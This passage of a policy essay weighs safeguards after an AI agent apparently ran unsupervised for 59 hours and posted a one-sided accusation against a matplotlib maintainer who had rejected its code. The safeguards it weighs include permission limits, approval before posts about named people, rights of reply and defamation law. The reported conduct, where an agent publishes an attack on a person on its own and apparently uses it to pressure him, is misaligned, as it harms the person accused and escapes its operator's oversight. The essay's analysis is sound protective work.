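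A technical restriction is harder to get around by mistake. If an agent can save drafts but has no password for the website, it can't publish anything, however it interprets its instructions. OpenAI recommends such limits for its own models, with a list of allowed tools and a time after which a model must stop until someone renews its permission. A daily limit would have forced the matplotlib operator to check on the agent at least once during its 59 hours of activity.

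### Rules for posts about named people

Agents could be required to get their operator's approval before publishing anything about a named person. A human would then have to decide to publish a one-sided account, and nobody could later claim that the agent had acted alone, though the account itself would be no fairer. Operators might approve posts without reading them. OpenAI warns that people who have to confirm too many trivial actions may start confirming everything automatically, so approval should be required only for posts about named people, which should be rare. The matplotlib operator might still have approved the accusation unread, but would then have had a much weaker excuse.

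Requiring a link to the full record would take almost no effort and would address both omission and steering, but few readers would follow the link. If one reader in ten did, the requirement would change about three minds in 100. It may help more indirectly, because a reporter who follows the link can pass the missing facts on to thousands of people.

A rule that agents must state the other party's reasons fairly would do more to prevent omissions, since readers would see those reasons without clicking. But the agent would judge its own fairness. A rule that posts must quote the other party's stated reason in full would be easier to check. Here, though, the agent had quoted Shambaugh's reason in its chronology, and the quotation didn't explain why he wanted a human to do the task. An honest agent would also have had to look at the issue's label and work out what it meant.

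Giving notice before publication could solve that problem. The agent could have sent Shambaugh a draft and asked what was wrong or missing. He could then have explained himself before anyone read the accusation, rather than a day later.

But a draft accusation can also work as a threat. Shambaugh thought the agent was trying to shame him into accepting its code, and a warning that the post would appear the next day could have put more pressure on him than the post itself. The sender should therefore ask only for corrections, and never offer to drop the post in return for something. Checking a draft also takes time, and a volunteer who is already struggling with poor code from agents won't want to correct their complaints as well.

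Naming the operator would give the accused person someone to ask for a correction and, if that failed, to sue. It probably wouldn't make readers more sceptical, since labelling political messages as AI-written barely reduced their effect. Some operators, such as those who criticise a powerful employer, have good reasons to stay anonymous. A website could keep the operator's name private unless a court ordered its release.

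These estimates come from experiments on other subjects. To test the rules directly, researchers could randomly assign readers to see the accusation as the agent published it, or the same accusation with a link, the other party's reasons or a reply added. They would need to let readers choose whether to go on to the thread, and also ask which side they believed.

### Code-hosting sites, rights of reply and the courts

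Matplotlib's rule that a human must take responsibility for new code protects maintainers' time, but it doesn't stop an agent from complaining about the rule. Maintainers on GitHub can block an account or lock a discussion. That could have removed the agent's comment linking to the accusation, but the accusation itself would have stayed online.

GitHub could require a working contact for the operator of every agent, and let anyone named in a post it hosts attach a reply. It already allows automated accounts only if a person sets them up, accepts its terms and takes responsibility for what they do. It also hosted the agent's website, so it had some control over the original thread, the agent's account and the accusation. But an agent can easily publish somewhere else.

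Some countries require newspapers or broadcasters to carry a reply from a person they have criticised. In 1974, the US Supreme Court struck down a Florida law that required this of newspapers, because it interfered with editors' decisions about what to print. A legal right of reply addresses the omission of one side's account if the reply appears where the accusation did, but the reply usually comes after many people have read the accusation. An agent could offer a reply voluntarily and much faster, because it runs day and night and could add the reply to the top of its post within minutes of receiving it.

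Defamation law offers less help against a selective account. In the United States, a person who sues generally has to show that someone published a false statement of fact about them and was at fault in doing so. Most of the agent's factual statements were accurate, and courts often treat a guess about someone's motives as opinion if readers can see what it is based on. Some courts also accept claims over true statements that together imply something false. Such a claim would suit Shambaugh's case better, but he would still have to prove the implication.

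A lawsuit may persuade other operators of AI agents to be more careful, but it comes far too late to influence the first readers. Shambaugh noted that, in theory, whoever deploys an agent is responsible for it. But to sue, he would first have had to find out who the operator was. A court would then have had to decide whether someone who let an agent publish unsupervised, and did not read the post, was careless enough to be liable. Robby Starbuck's suit against Google doesn't settle that question, because it concerns a large company's own AI and the court has only refused to dismiss it.

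### Who the rules would restrict

The most serious objection is that people with real grievances also write one-sided accounts. Someone whose employer has cheated them can't always link to the full record, because the employer may hold it. The worker may not know the employer's reasons, and giving the employer notice could invite retaliation. If platforms removed every one-sided post, they would silence many of these people, while a company with a communications department could easily meet the requirements.

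The rules should depend on who is making the complaint. A person who asks an agent to help publish their own story should have the same freedom as someone who types it themselves. The case for restrictions is much stronger when an agent publishes its own complaint without being asked, because the agent doesn't lose wages or safety by waiting a day and the person it accuses can lose a great deal.

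This distinction will sometimes be hard to apply. An operator with a grudge could claim that the agent acted alone, or claim an agent's attack as their own speech to avoid the restrictions. The second claim is less of a problem because the operator would be accepting responsibility for the post.

Operators of open software can also ignore all of this, and Shambaugh wrote that such software had already reached hundreds of thousands of personal computers. No default will stop someone who wants an agent to attack people. But if the statement is true, the matplotlib operator was careless rather than malicious. Someone that careless will probably leave most default settings alone, so a default that requires approval before an agent publishes accusations would protect people from that kind of operator.
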